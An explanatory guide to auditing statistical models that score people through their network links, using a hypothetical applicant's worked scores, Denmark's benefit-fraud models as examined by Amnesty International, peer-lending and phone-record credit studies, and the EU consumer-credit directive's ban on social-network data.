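# Auditing models that score people through their network connections

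## How a model judges a person by their connections

A relational model is a statistical model that scores a person using data about other people linked to them. Banks use such models to look for money laundering and card fraud, insurers to pick out suspicious claims, benefit agencies to choose whom to investigate, and social platforms to rank or restrict accounts. The links may be phone calls, payments, shared addresses or devices, family ties or follows. The output is usually a number, and if it is above some threshold, it sends the case to an investigator or triggers a decision directly.

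These models exist because organised fraud often leaves little trace in any one account. Someone who opens ten accounts under ten names can make each look ordinary, but the ten tend to share a phone, an address or a bank card. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes fraud as visible in the pattern of connections, where it forms rings that are dense in places where legitimate activity is sparse. Telephone companies encountered this early. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014) recounts how researchers found fraudulent phone accounts close together in the call network, because fraudsters rang each other or the same numbers.

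Scale is the other reason. In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) linked a couple of million insurance claims to the policyholders, brokers, experts and garages involved in them. In one small extract of that network, one garage had 501 claims, of which six were labelled fraudulent and four legitimate. A claims handler could not realistically read all 501 to see what a new claim was connected to.

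### Nodes, links and labels

Ana is a hypothetical applicant whom a fraud model has to score. The operator has records of four people connected to her. B lives at the same address, C has used the same device, D is her brother, and E is someone she pays. All of them except E already have fraud flags.

Ana and the other four are nodes, and each recorded connection between two of them is a link, or edge. Any node linked to Ana is her neighbour, even if the two don't know each other. For example, C may be a stranger who bought her old phone. Nodes can also represent things other than people. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues gave every claim and every party a node and drew links only between a claim and a party, so two claims are connected only through a garage or policyholder they share. Another operator might leave out the garage and link the two claims directly, which would make them neighbours.

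A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from or spreads, such as "confirmed fraud". Labels are scarce. In the insurer's data, less than one percent of a year's claims went through a formal investigation, and fewer than half of those investigations ended in a fraud label. A claim without a label is one that nobody examined.

Relational models mostly rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Sociologists were writing about it in the 1920s. If flagged people were no more likely than anyone else to have flagged neighbours, the operator could learn nothing about Ana from her links.

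### A vote among neighbours

The simplest design lets the neighbours vote. Macskassy and Provost (2007), in *Classification in Networked Data*, give it this form:

P(i) = (1/Z) × Σ w(i,j) × P(j)

Here P(i) is the estimated probability that person i is a fraudster, the sum runs over i's neighbours j, w(i,j) is the weight of the link between them, and Z is the total of those weights. With equal weights, Ana's vote is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. If the operator counted the payment link double, the result would be 3/5, or 0.6.

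Neighbours often have no label, so the method gives them provisional estimates, computes everybody's vote, replaces the provisional estimates with the new votes, and repeats until the figures settle. Ana's estimate and B's can therefore depend on each other. Macskassy and Provost tested this on twelve benchmark data sets, using only the links and some of the labels, and it did well enough that they urged researchers to use it as a regular baseline.

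Few operators would score a person on the neighbours alone. The rule for Ana adds her own record:

score = 0.4 × own risk + 0.6 × share of neighbours who are flagged

The operator flags anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Ana's own risk, calculated from her own file, is 0.2. Her score is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53, so the operator flags her. A person's own record can contribute at most 0.4, which is below the threshold, so under this rule nobody is flagged without a flagged neighbour, however bad their own file. Someone with a spotless file is flagged if at least five in six of their neighbours are.

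### Spreading suspicion

A vote uses labels one step away, or further only by way of estimates. Other systems start from the known frauds and let suspicion flow outward. The usual tool is personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages:

r = αWr + (1−α)v

The method computes r, a list with one score for each node. The list v holds the starting suspicion, which in Ana's network is one third each on B, C and D, and zero on Ana and E. The table W gives the share of its score that each node passes to every other node, with each node dividing its score equally among its neighbours. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score that arrives over links, and the remaining 1−α goes back to the starting points in every round. A computer begins with any r, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new r, and repeats until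 the scores stop changing.

Written out as a sum, the solution is r = (1−α)(v + αWv + α²W²v + …), so suspicion that has travelled k links enters with a factor of α to the power k. At the common setting of 0.85, that factor is still 0.44 after five links. (Bahi writes the formula with α as the share that returns to the start, so 0.15 in one system's documentation can mean the same as 0.85 in another's.)

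Suppose Ana's four links were the whole network. With α = 0.85, the scores are 0.46 for Ana, 0.15 each for B, C and D, and 0.10 for E. Ana ranks above the three flagged people because they pass score only to her, while she splits hers four ways. E has a clean record but still scores 0.10 because Ana sent E payments. E's clean record doesn't lower Ana's score, which would still be 0.46 without E, whereas in the vote E's presence lowers her score from 1 to 0.75.

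In the insurance work, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues adapted the method to their two kinds of node, following a system for detecting social-security fraud in Belgium. They also divided each link's weight by the square roots of the number of links at its two ends, which reduces the influence of a garage or broker with thousands of claims. Known frauds start with a score of 1. Every other claim starts with 0, whether investigators cleared it or nobody examined it, so an exoneration does not count in the neighbours' favour.

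### Network features in an ordinary classifier

An operator can also summarise the network in a few columns of a table and apply a standard method such as logistic regression, which multiplies each column's value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Practitioners call this featurisation. *Networks vs. fraud* (2015), an article by Bart Baesens and co-authors for members of INFORMS, the operations-research society, recommends it partly because a simple model on rich data remains understandable to the people who must act on it.

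The insurance model shows what the columns look like. For each claim Óskarsdóttir and colleagues recorded:

- how many parties the claim involves, and how many other claims those parties have;
- what fraction of those other claims are known frauds, and what fraction investigators cleared;
- whether there is any known fraud among them at all, yes or no;
- the claim's own spreading score, and the lower quartile, median and maximum of the scores around it.

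The yes-or-no column was already one of the insurer's working rules for picking claims to investigate. Ana's values would be four neighbours, three flagged, a fraction of 0.75 and a yes. Her scoring rule is a tiny model of this type, with two columns and the weights 0.4 and 0.6. This design makes a system easier to check because the influence of other people sits in named columns, which an analyst can remove before running the model again.

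### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network, or GNN, learns its own summaries of the neighbourhood. Each node begins with a list of numbers describing it, h, and a layer of the network replaces that list with a blend of the node's numbers and its neighbours'. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses a plain version of the layer:

new h(v) = σ( M × mean of h(v) and h(u) for every neighbour u )

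The mean is an ordinary average. M is a table of weights that the network learns in training and applies to every node. σ is a fixed nonlinear function that lets stacked layers represent more than a straight-line relation. If each node had only one number, 1 for "flagged" or 0 for "not flagged", the average for Ana and her four neighbours would be 3/5, or 0.6, because three of the five are flagged. M and σ would then transform that average. After the last layer, the network turns Ana's final list into a fraud score.

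The way a model averages neighbours can affect a person's score. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), which introduced a widely used design called GraphSAGE, keeps a node's own numbers separate from the neighbourhood average so the network can weigh the two separately. GraphSAGE can also average a random sample of neighbours to save computation. With a sample of two, Ana's neighbourhood average would be 1 if the sample were B and C, or 1/2 if it were D and E.

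A second layer repeats the operation, but each neighbour's list now includes data from that neighbour's own neighbours. If E shares a bank account with F, whom Ana has never heard of, F's data enter E's list in the first layer and Ana's in the second. Bahi gives the general rule that a network with L layers uses everything up to L links away and nothing beyond. In the insurer's data, the busiest expert had links to 125,951 claims, so two layers are enough for the score of any one of those claims to draw on all the others.

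The extra reach can improve accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares networks that sort research papers by subject with and without citation links. Without the links, one layer got 53 percent right and two layers 56 percent. With them, the figures were 71 and 80 percent. Research papers don't choose citations to mislead a classifier, but fraudsters do connect to legitimate accounts as camouflage, and plain averaging then dilutes the signal. Bahi describes the usual remedy, averaging only over neighbours whose estimated relevance passes a threshold. Ana's result would then also depend on which of her four neighbours the network had kept, which the final score doesn't show. Explainers, methods that report which links or features led to a score, are meant to recover that information.

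### "Guilt by association" as a technical term

Macskassy and Provost describe a telecom monitor that, by 1997, was checking whether an account had dialled the same numbers as earlier fraudulent accounts. *Communities of Interest* (Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky, 2001), which uses the phrase "guilt by association" in its figure captions, describes a method tried at AT&T. A week after each new account was activated, the method found the numbers it was most in contact with, then ranked the new accounts by how much known fraud was among those numbers. Among 105 cases that went to the company's security staff, the share confirmed as fraud rose with the number of fraudulent nodes nearby, but these cases provide little evidence about customers who weren't investigated.

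*Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009) describes AT&T's "guilt by association" module. Fraudsters were setting up free lines to adult chat services under false business names, and AT&T found new fraudulent lines by watching the people who had called earlier ones. These callers "were not necessarily fraudulent themselves", but an account connected to several known frauds got a higher fraud score, perhaps high enough to put its holder on an investigation list.

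The technique spread beyond unpaid phone bills. Princeton CITP's *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, a blog post drawing on *New York Times* reporting, reports that the FBI asked several phone companies for this kind of analysis of Americans' calls, and that Verizon refused but AT&T did not. Macskassy and Provost also proposed using their neighbour vote for "suspicion scoring" in communication and surveillance networks.

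### What an audit is

An audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, with evidence that others could re-examine. The operator's staff may carry one out before launch, or a consultancy or university team may do it under contract. Regulators, courts and national audit offices can sometimes compel an operator to hand over data. Journalists and campaign groups work from outside, using leaked files, public-records requests and the letters that scored people receive. What each of them can find depends largely on their access. For example, an outsider who has only Ana's rejection letter can't compare her scores with and without her links, because that requires running the model.

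The work has a natural order. Nobody can judge whether a link may count before knowing that the system holds it, and a link that the law rules out needs no accuracy test. For Ana the steps are these:

1. Find the links. List every connection that the system stores about her, and where each one came from.
2. Decide which links may count. Sharing a device with C and being D's sister raise different legal and moral questions.
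3. Test whether the links predict anything. Check in past cases whether people with flagged neighbours turned out to commit fraud more often than others did.
4. Measure how much of the score comes from other people, for Ana and for everyone else with a flag.
5. Test the explanation. If the operator tells Ana that the shared device was the reason, check that the model in fact relied on it.
6. Check the appeal. Ana needs a way to show that she sold the phone before C ever used it, an official with the power to change the result, and a correction that reaches every other score her flag has raised.

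## Finding out which links a system uses

A list of Ana's links can't come from design documents alone, because they describe the links the developers meant to use, while the database holds whatever the record-matching produced. An auditor therefore starts from one scored person and traces each number in the score back to a record. For Ana the result might look like this (the details are as invented as she is):

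| Link | Source | How the operator matched the records | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, same address | Population register | Identical address code | B registered there in 2016, Ana in 2021; no end date for B |
| C, same device | Operator's own login records | Identical device number | Ana's last login in March 2023, C's first in May 2023 |
| D, brother | Population register | Same parents' ID numbers | Permanent |
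| E, payment | Bank transfers | Account number, then name | Last payment 14 months ago |

Two of the four already look doubtful. Ana and C never used the phone in the same period, and B may be a housemate or someone who left before Ana arrived.

The inventory also has to show how many links away a person can be and still affect someone. Ana's rule looks only one link away, but people further away can also affect her unless investigators set the flags on B, C and D. If the same model flagged B last month because of B's own neighbours, those neighbours now affect Ana, and each further run can extend the chain by one link. The inventory therefore has to record who or what set each neighbour's flag, and when.

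The last entries are the names of whoever supplied each record, built the model and acts on the score. Only the keeper of the population register can correct B's address. The builder is responsible for wrongly linking two people who used the same phone at different times, and the office that acts on the score can drop the case.

### How a link goes wrong

Suppose the operator matches people by name and date of birth, and Ana's brother D shares both with a convicted fraudster. The system merges the two men's records and gives D the fraudster's flag. Without that flag, two of Ana's four neighbours are flagged, and her score is 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38, too low for her to be flagged. A merged record usually contains details that could not all belong to one person, such as two home addresses on the same dates or full-time jobs in distant towns. The opposite error splits one person into two. If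 B appears under both her maiden and married names, Ana has four flagged neighbours out of five, and her score rises to 0.56.

If B is a former tenant who never updated the register after moving out, the link itself is false. Removing it leaves two flagged neighbours out of three and a score of 0.48, so Ana would not have been flagged without this stale address. The signs of this error are a start date with no end date and, often, a newer address for B in another source, such as payroll data.

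An auditor needs to know which links the operator looked for as well as which it kept. Suppose C and Ana had shared a library computer instead of a phone. The signs of this would be the number of accounts on the device and logins that stop when the library closes. If the operator had linked Ana to 40 other library users, none of them flagged, her share would fall to 3 in 44 and her score to 0.12. If it had searched outward from known frauds and stored only the link to C, her score would stay at 0.53.

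### The Danish registers

Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) is the Danish authority that pays pensions, child benefit, maternity pay and other benefits, about 260 billion kroner a year. Its Joint Data Unit, set up in 2015, merges public registers and runs models over them to produce an "undringsliste", a list of cases that make an official wonder. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) is the most detailed public account of these models. They resemble a classifier with network features, since they use columns about a person's household, partner and family. Neither Amnesty nor UDK calls them graph models, and nothing in the published documentation suggests that they take a vote among neighbours or spread scores along links.

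Amnesty International and Udbetaling Danmark disagree even on the list of registers. Amnesty names ten databases, including the civil registration system (CPR), which holds addresses, marriages and family relationships; the buildings register (BBR), which holds the size and rooms of each home; and the business register (CVR), which covers who owns companies. Udbetaling Danmark (2024) counts nine registers from five authorities, plus its own systems, and denies using any sensitive or private data. Its board sent this account to the employment minister two weeks after Amnesty's report.

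One of Amnesty's ten databases holds regional health data. According to the board's account, the unit uses people's contacts with municipalities and regions as a clue to where they are. Danish regions run the hospitals, so Amnesty and the board may be describing the same records. That might also explain "regional contact", an input to one of the models whose meaning Amnesty couldn't establish. A published list of the fields taken from each register would show whether this is right.

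The registers also contain mistakes. A UDK official told Amnesty that the buildings register had many, more than the civil register, because owners have to report changes and some don't. Some links begin as guesses. Under Danish law, UDK and the municipalities exchange information about a recipient's "presumed cohabitant" and "presumed household members". An inventory should mark these links separately from marriages and registered addresses.

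### The three models

"Really single" checks people who receive the extra child allowance or pension supplement for single people. It is an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks an input at random and splits the data at a random value until each person is separated from the rest. Unusual people are separated after fewer splits, and the score comes from the average number of splits over many repetitions. The method needs no examples of fraud, and a high score means only that a person is unlike the others.

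The known inputs include income, marriage, whom the person has lived with, length of stay in the area, and a "housing score" built from floor space and number of rooms. Another is the time since the father of a new child was single, so a mother's score could depend on the father's relationship history. The low-income input picks out people who could hardly manage on what they earn, presumably because a hidden partner might be helping them. It serves as a proxy for a link that no register contains, so it belongs in the inventory too.

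The model guesses whether people are cohabiting, which has no firm definition. According to UDK's guidelines, there are "no fixed boundaries" between single and cohabiting, and two people can cohabit without being in a relationship. Officials gave twenty adults registered in a two-room flat as an example of a suspicious pattern. A flat whose former tenants never deregistered would look much the same, and a home with three generations in it would look somewhat similar. Amnesty cites figures by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter (2022) showing that 3 percent of older people in the Danish majority live in extended families, compared with 22 percent of those from Turkey and 41 percent of those from Pakistan. Address data can also make a real couple look separated. One man told Amnesty that his municipality wanted to list him as separated after 46 years of marriage because his wife lived in a nursing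 home, though Amnesty doesn't say that a model picked him out.

"Fictitious employment" looks for people who claim maternity pay based on a sham job. Its inputs include the length of the contract, a pay rise shortly before the leave, and whether the claimant's family owns or runs the company. The last input requires linking the claimant to the employer, the employer to its owner, and the owner to the claimant through a family tie, which probably means joining the business and civil registers.

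The method is naive Bayes, which compares how common each input is among known frauds and among everyone else, then multiplies the resulting ratios as if the inputs were independent. Amnesty gives the number of known frauds as 25 in one passage and roughly 30 in others, all from 2016. Suppose 10 of 25 involved a family firm, against 2 percent of other claims, so that this input multiplies the odds of fraud by 20. With so few cases, the true share among frauds could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 61 percent, so the right multiplier might be anywhere from about 10 to about 30. If investigators in 2016 found their cases by focusing on family firms, the multiplier also reflects that focus.

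UDK uses "Model abroad" to find pensioners who have left Denmark without telling it. The model scores the strength of a person's ties to each foreign country, relative to other recipients, from inputs such as citizenship, border crossings, property, bank accounts and "unknown spouse". UDK's staff then search among those with medium or high ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination by nationality. UDK replied that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad, that the model selects only people with weak ties or none to Denmark, and that citizenship alone never counts as more than a weak tie. Outsiders cannot test these claims without the weights, which UDK withheld.

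Before publication UDK gave Amnesty these figures for 2023:

| Model | Cases the control team took | Investigations opened | Benefits stopped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really single | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Model abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Fictitious employment, with checks on income during leave | 491 | 207 | 72 |

Amnesty calculates from the table that 54 percent of the "Really single" investigations and almost 90 percent of those from "Model abroad" produced no result. Udbetaling Danmark (UDK) had warned that cases opened in one year may close in another, so these percentages are rough, but timing alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two models. UDK defends "Model abroad" on the grounds that the 36 decisions were worth 9.2 million kroner and that an automatic filter removes 98 percent of pensioners before anyone looks at a case. The filter still has to process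 every pensioner's data.

### What UDK refused

In January 2024 Amnesty asked UDK's data scientists to take part in a joint audit. They refused in February, and a freedom-of-information request in March produced documents on four models with many inputs and all the weights blacked out. UDK withheld the code and the data, according to *How We Did It*, an article by Amnesty's researchers for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. UDK argued that the data were too sensitive and that details of the models would show fraudsters how to get round them.

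The second argument has some merit, because anyone who knew that a family-owned employer counts against a claim could arrange the sham job through a friend. It is a much weaker reason for withholding results, and a confidential audit would address it anyway. UDK has already accepted confidentiality once. In 2023 Pelle Dragsted, a member of parliament, asked which public and private registers the Joint Data Unit draws on, what it takes from them and which algorithms it uses, according to Folketinget's *DIU Alm.del* (2023). This was very nearly a request for the link inventory. Parliament's digital committee received an answer that August, but in confidence, so it did not help researchers or the people scored.

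Some of the information Amnesty requested didn't exist. UDK replied that it had no demographic figures to compare with the risk classifications, and that it constantly overwrote its information on high-risk cases. It had used performance measures while developing the models but hadn't documented them. Yet UDK's staff told Amnesty that they try to keep the share of real fraud cases that a model catches roughly equal across demographic groups. Calculating that share requires knowing which group each case belongs to, so either UDK had group data at some point or the check was informal.

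Overwriting protects privacy, as Amnesty concedes, but it destroys evidence. According to Amnesty, UDK reruns its models monthly. If Ana's operator did the same and kept only the latest run, nobody could show that she had ever scored 0.53, or why, once the register had corrected B's address.

### Who is responsible

The decisions are legally UDK's, but UDK has no employees. ATP, a self-governing institution and Denmark's largest pension company, supplies all the staff and IT, and its staff run the Joint Data Unit. NNIT, an IT company, builds the maternity-benefit models to ATP's specifications, but ATP controls the models and can alter them. ATP told Amnesty that it sets no data-protection or human-rights requirements for NNIT because NNIT doesn't carry out the checks itself. When Amnesty asked NNIT about the contract, NNIT cited confidentiality.

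The cases then go to UDK's control team or to a municipality, which receives the predictions without an explanation of how they were calculated. An official in Copenhagen's control unit said that in these cases "more often than not there is no fraud". Copenhagen's letter to the people concerned mentions a comparison of registers "based on certain criteria" but doesn't name the criteria. *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, attributes 33 percent of the municipalities' control cases to these referrals from the Joint Data Unit and 10 percent to anonymous reports.

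UDK stresses that no model stops a benefit, since a caseworker must examine every case, hear the recipient and explain how to complain. That is an important safeguard, but a caseworker who can't see why a name is on the list will find it hard to notice that it is there because of an old address.

Supervision is just as divided. The employment ministry told Amnesty that it has no power to instruct UDK, and officials said that UDK's board can't do much about the data and ethics guidelines that ATP writes. The data protection authority said that it steps in only after a complaint or inquiry, and people who don't know that a model selected them are unlikely to make one. The digitalisation minister told parliament that she saw no grounds to look further because neither UDK nor municipal control came under her ministry (Bjerre, 2023, *DIU Alm.del*). UDK's board answers that the national appeals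 board, the data protection authority, its clients, and internal and external auditors all oversee it, and that its machine-learning models contain no "black box". Both claims may be true, but neither is a published test of the models.

The employment minister forwarded the board's account to parliament in December 2024 and noted several of its statements (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse*, 2024). Danish authorities don't appear to have published any findings of their own on the models in 2025 or 2026. Meanwhile, the government has drafted a law to make it easier for public bodies to use AI on citizens' data and in casework. Critics in Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) object that the draft isn't clear enough about how people are to stay in control.

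### The records an audit needs

Amnesty had two years, 34 interviews and a freedom-of-information law, and it still couldn't test a single score. An operator that wants its model to be auditable has to keep at least the following:

- a dated copy of every score that led to action, with the model version, the inputs as they stood that day, and the neighbours and flags behind them;
- for each link, the source, the matching rule, the start and end dates, and whether somebody recorded the link or inferred it;
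- for each flag, who or what set it, and the outcome of any investigation, including a clearance;
- the full list from every run, with the cases that the control team turned down and a random sample of people the model passed over;
- totals by demographic group, which can outlive the personal records;
- the names of the supplier, the builder and the office that acts, and contracts that oblige each of them to open its part to an auditor.

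Such an archive is itself a sensitive database, so the operator should seal it and set a deletion date that falls after the last day someone like Ana can appeal.

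## Deciding which links may count against a borrower

Even if the operator has corrected every error in Ana's list of links, some links may not belong in her score, however well they predict. Credit illustrates this well because lenders have strong evidence that links predict default. According to *Retail credit scoring using fine-grained payment data* (2020), 52 percent of the clients who had transacted with a defaulter were defaulters themselves, compared with 0.8 percent of all clients.

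A lender that ignored such a strong signal would make more bad loans, and its other borrowers would pay for them. But 48 percent of the clients with such a transaction had not defaulted, and a lender that relied on the link alone would refuse them because of someone else's debts. The figure also does not show what share of defaulters the link would catch. If one client in a thousand had dealt with a defaulter, the link would catch only 6.5 percent of defaulters.

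A payment can also mean very different things. A landlord loses income when a tenant stops paying rent, and two people who send each other money every week may share a budget. Someone who once sold a bicycle to a defaulter has no such financial tie, but all three relationships appear as the same link in the data.

### Four questions about each link

Suppose Ana applies for a loan. The lender uses the same rule and the same four links, but with a recorded default in place of each fraud flag. Her score is again 0.53, and the lender turns her down. For each link, an auditor can ask whether Ana chose it, whether it bears on her ability to repay, whether she can end it, and whether it stands in for race or origin.

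| Link | Chosen? | Bears on repayment? | Can she end it? | Stands in for race or origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, same address | Perhaps, if they are housemates | Only if they share rent or bills | By moving, or by getting the register corrected | Possibly, where housing is segregated |
| C, same device | No | No | No, the logins are in the past | Possibly, through who buys used phones |
| D, brother | No | Only if she has taken on his debts | No | Yes, because siblings usually share an origin |
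| E, payment | Yes | Perhaps, if it is rent or a loan | Yes, though old payments stay on record | Possibly, if it goes to family abroad |

The question about repayment deserves the most weight because it is the only one about the loan itself. Some links clearly pass. If two people apply for a loan together, EU law requires the lender to assess their joint capacity to repay. If Ana had guaranteed her brother's debts, his default could cost her money, but the guarantee is her own commitment, so the lender can count it without looking at D's record. Many links that pass are facts about the borrower's own finances, which the lender could have recorded directly.

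This test excludes C and D from Ana's score. One of her two remaining neighbours, B, is in default, so the score is 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38, and she gets the loan. The lender should keep B in the score only if it can show that Ana and B share costs. Without B, the score is 0.08.

An auditor cannot tell whether a link is a proxy for race just by inspecting it, because a neutral-looking connection may closely follow ethnic lines. In *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) raise this concern about the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, colour, religion, national origin or age. Because people tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily), a score based on a borrower's friends can reintroduce these characteristics. Auditors need data to measure this effect, and research on a lending website shows one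 way to do so.

### Friends who lend their own money

On the American site Prosper.com, people bid to fund small unsecured loans to one another. Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan found in *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* (2013) that borrowers with friends on the site were more likely to get a loan, paid lower interest and defaulted less. An earlier draft, *Social Networks as Signaling Mechanisms* (2009), describes the study design and the sample of 205,132 loan requests made between January 2007 and May 2008, of which lenders funded 16,500.

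Lin and colleagues sorted each borrower's friends by what the friends had done on the site. They then estimated how much each type of friend multiplied the risk of default at any given moment, holding credit grade, debts and other standard data constant. The total number of friends made no detectable difference, but the type did:

| Friends who | Risk of default multiplied by |
|---|---|
| had no verified role on the site | 1.05 (too close to 1 to count as an effect) |
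| had registered as lenders | 0.91 |
| had already lent to someone | 0.88 |
| bid on this borrower's loan | 0.86 |
| bid and won a share of it | 0.79 |

One explanation is that people try harder to repay a friend. Lin and colleagues doubt that this is the main one, because friends typically supplied less than 1 percent of a loan. They think a friend's bid reveals something the friend knows about the borrower. If so, the result supports counting cases where someone who knows the borrower chooses to put money into a particular loan. It offers little support for counting a shared address or an old phone, since nobody connected to Ana in those ways has vouched for her or declined to.

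The site also had groups, which lenders judged less reliably. Borrowers in university or employer groups, which had to check that members belonged, paid about 1.2 percentage points less interest and defaulted less. Borrowers in religious groups were also more likely to get a loan and paid between 0.7 and 2 points less, but their default rate was no lower, so the discount did not reflect lower risk. Group membership also gives an odd result on the four questions, because borrowers chose their groups but could not leave until they had repaid.

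To test whether friendships were a proxy for race, Lin and colleagues paid assistants to code the race, age and sex of people in borrowers' photographs. When they added these details to the analysis, the estimates for friends hardly changed. An auditor can do the same by adding race or origin to the model and checking whether the link's weight shrinks. The check on Prosper was limited because only about half of the funded loans had a photograph of an adult, and the assistants had to guess race from it.

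Prosper's lenders saw a borrower's friends alongside the credit grade and made their own judgments. Other firms have used friends to calculate a score. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that Lenddo, a company active in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, scored people on their education, jobs, number of followers, and who their friends were. Applicants agreed to let Lenddo scan accounts such as Facebook, Gmail and LinkedIn. That consent doesn't cover the friends whose details affect the score, who haven't applied for anything.

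### Phone records and people without a credit history

The argument for network data is strongest for people a bank knows almost nothing about. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (2020), led by Óskarsdóttir, who also led the insurance research, tests phone records as a substitute for the information the bank lacks. It combines call records covering 90 million phone numbers with data on two million bank customers, and builds scores for about 22,000 people with credit cards. It applies the spreading method from the insurance research to defaulters and phone calls.

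The usual measure of such a score is the AUC. Take one customer who defaulted and one who didn't, at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. A coin toss would get 0.5. The results were:

- 0.899 with the bank's own data on the customer;
- 0.923 after adding the customer's own calling behaviour, such as how often and how long they called;
- 0.922 after also adding arrears among the people they called.

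Using calling behaviour put about 24 more of every thousand such pairs in the right order, and adding the contacts' arrears brought no further improvement. A lender could therefore have had the whole gain without knowing whether anyone the customer rang was in arrears. However, the people studied already had a card from a bank, and contacts might matter more for applicants with no bank record.

Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, matched call records to repayments on credit from a South American telephone company. The riskiest fifth of customers by their measure were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth, and the method worked about as well for people without a financial history as for those with a thin one. This is good evidence for using phone data to reach new borrowers, but weaker evidence for judging them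 by their contacts, because much of a phone record describes the customer's own behavior.

Óskarsdóttir's team recommends using call data only in the borrower's favour. This is a sensible minimum, and it would protect Ana from being refused because of C's default. Network data could still harm borrowers, because lenders can treat the lack of a good sign as a bad one. On Prosper, borrowers whose lender friends didn't bid on their loan paid about 0.2 percentage points more interest. And when a lender has a fixed amount to lend, approving one applicant because of their connections means refusing another.

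### What happens once friendships count

All these results come from people who mostly chose their friends without a lender in mind. Wei and colleagues use a mathematical model, starting with the lender, to study what would change if people knew that their friends affected their credit.

Each person has a true creditworthiness, which the lender sees only through an imperfect record. Let c be the precision of that record, meaning one divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher c means a better record. Friends resemble each other, but not perfectly, and the model's units make the variance of the difference between them 1. A friend's record is therefore evidence about Ana with two sources of error, the errors in the record (variance 1/c) and the difference between the friend and Ana (variance 1). Its precision as evidence about her is c/(c+1), and the lender's best estimate for a person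 with n friends is

estimate = [ c × own record + c/(c+1) × sum of friends' records ] / [ c + n × c/(c+1) ]

With c = 1, each friend counts half as much as the person's own record, so four friends together outweigh it two to one. With c = 9, each friend counts a tenth as much, and the person's own record makes up 71 percent of the estimate. Network data therefore have the most influence on estimates for people with poor records, the people they are supposed to help.

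If Ana cares about her score, she accepts a friend with a bad record only if she likes the person enough to make up for the harm to the lender's estimate of her. People more creditworthy than Ana apply the same test to her. The parameter λ measures how choosy people are, and equals 1 if they don't care about their scores. Two people who meet, and whose creditworthiness differs by d, become friends with probability exp(−λd²/2). As λ rises, people have fewer friends, which gives the lender less evidence, but those friends are more like them, so each one is better evidence.

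If people begin with ten friends on average and λ rises from 1 to 4, they end up with five in the model. The precision of each friend's record as evidence becomes cλ/(c+λ), and the total precision of the lender's estimate is as follows.

| Quality of own records | Ten friends, λ = 1 | Five friends, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor (c = 1) | 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 | 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 |
| Good (c = 4) | 4 + 10 × 0.8 = 12 | 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 |

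The score gets worse where records are poor and better where they are good. In both cases people have lost half their friendships, and the remaining friends are more alike than before.

A second version of the model has two kinds of people, good risks and bad risks. The good risks reject the bad ones. The bad risks also avoid each other, because each such friendship adds to the lender's suspicion, but they can't be as selective as the good risks. Once friendships depend on creditworthiness, having few friends becomes a sign of being a bad risk.

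In a third version of the model, people can work to improve their own finances, and a friend's efforts make theirs more worthwhile. Wei and colleagues give an example with four bad risks. Each makes enough effort to have a one-in-five chance of becoming a good risk if none of them are friends, and a one-in-two chance if all four are. Either situation can last, since nobody gains by changing a single friendship.

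Wei and colleagues did not observe anyone dropping a friend, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also depends on whether people know that lenders look at their friends and can roughly tell which friends are bad risks. When people often misjudge each other, the model gives friends' records less weight. Still, wherever the scoring is public, people have a reason to drop risky friends. Counting only the links that people chose has a drawback, even though it seems fairer, because those are the links they can cut. Ana can't stop being D's sister, but she could refuse to let a friend with debts move in.

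INFORMS's *No credit history?*, a public summary of the research, mentions giving a person's own conduct more weight as a partial remedy. If Ana's lender weighted her own risk and her neighbours equally, she would score 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.475 and get the loan. INFORMS reports that Wei and colleagues cautiously expect the gain in access to credit to outweigh the risks of segregation and discrimination if regulation is adequate.

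### The European rule on social networks

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) is stricter about links drawn from social networks. Before granting consumer credit, a lender must assess whether the borrower can repay, using information about the borrower's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. According to the European Parliament's summary, this information must be relevant and accurate, as well as necessary and proportionate to the loan. Article 18(3) of the directive excludes one source: "Social networks shall not be considered as an external source". The lender must also verify the information and keep a record of it, which an auditor can ask to see.

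Article 19(5) closes an obvious way round the rule. Lenders often consult shared databases of people's debts, and the European Union forbids them to process any personal data from social networks that such a database contains. The borrower has rights as well. If the assessment involves automated processing, she can ask for a person at the lender to explain it, hear her side and review the decision. (In the United States, lenders have to send notices giving their reasons for a refusal.)

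EU member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Directives apply to lenders through national law, so an auditor has to check the wording in the borrower's country. The directive doesn't cover loans secured by a mortgage.

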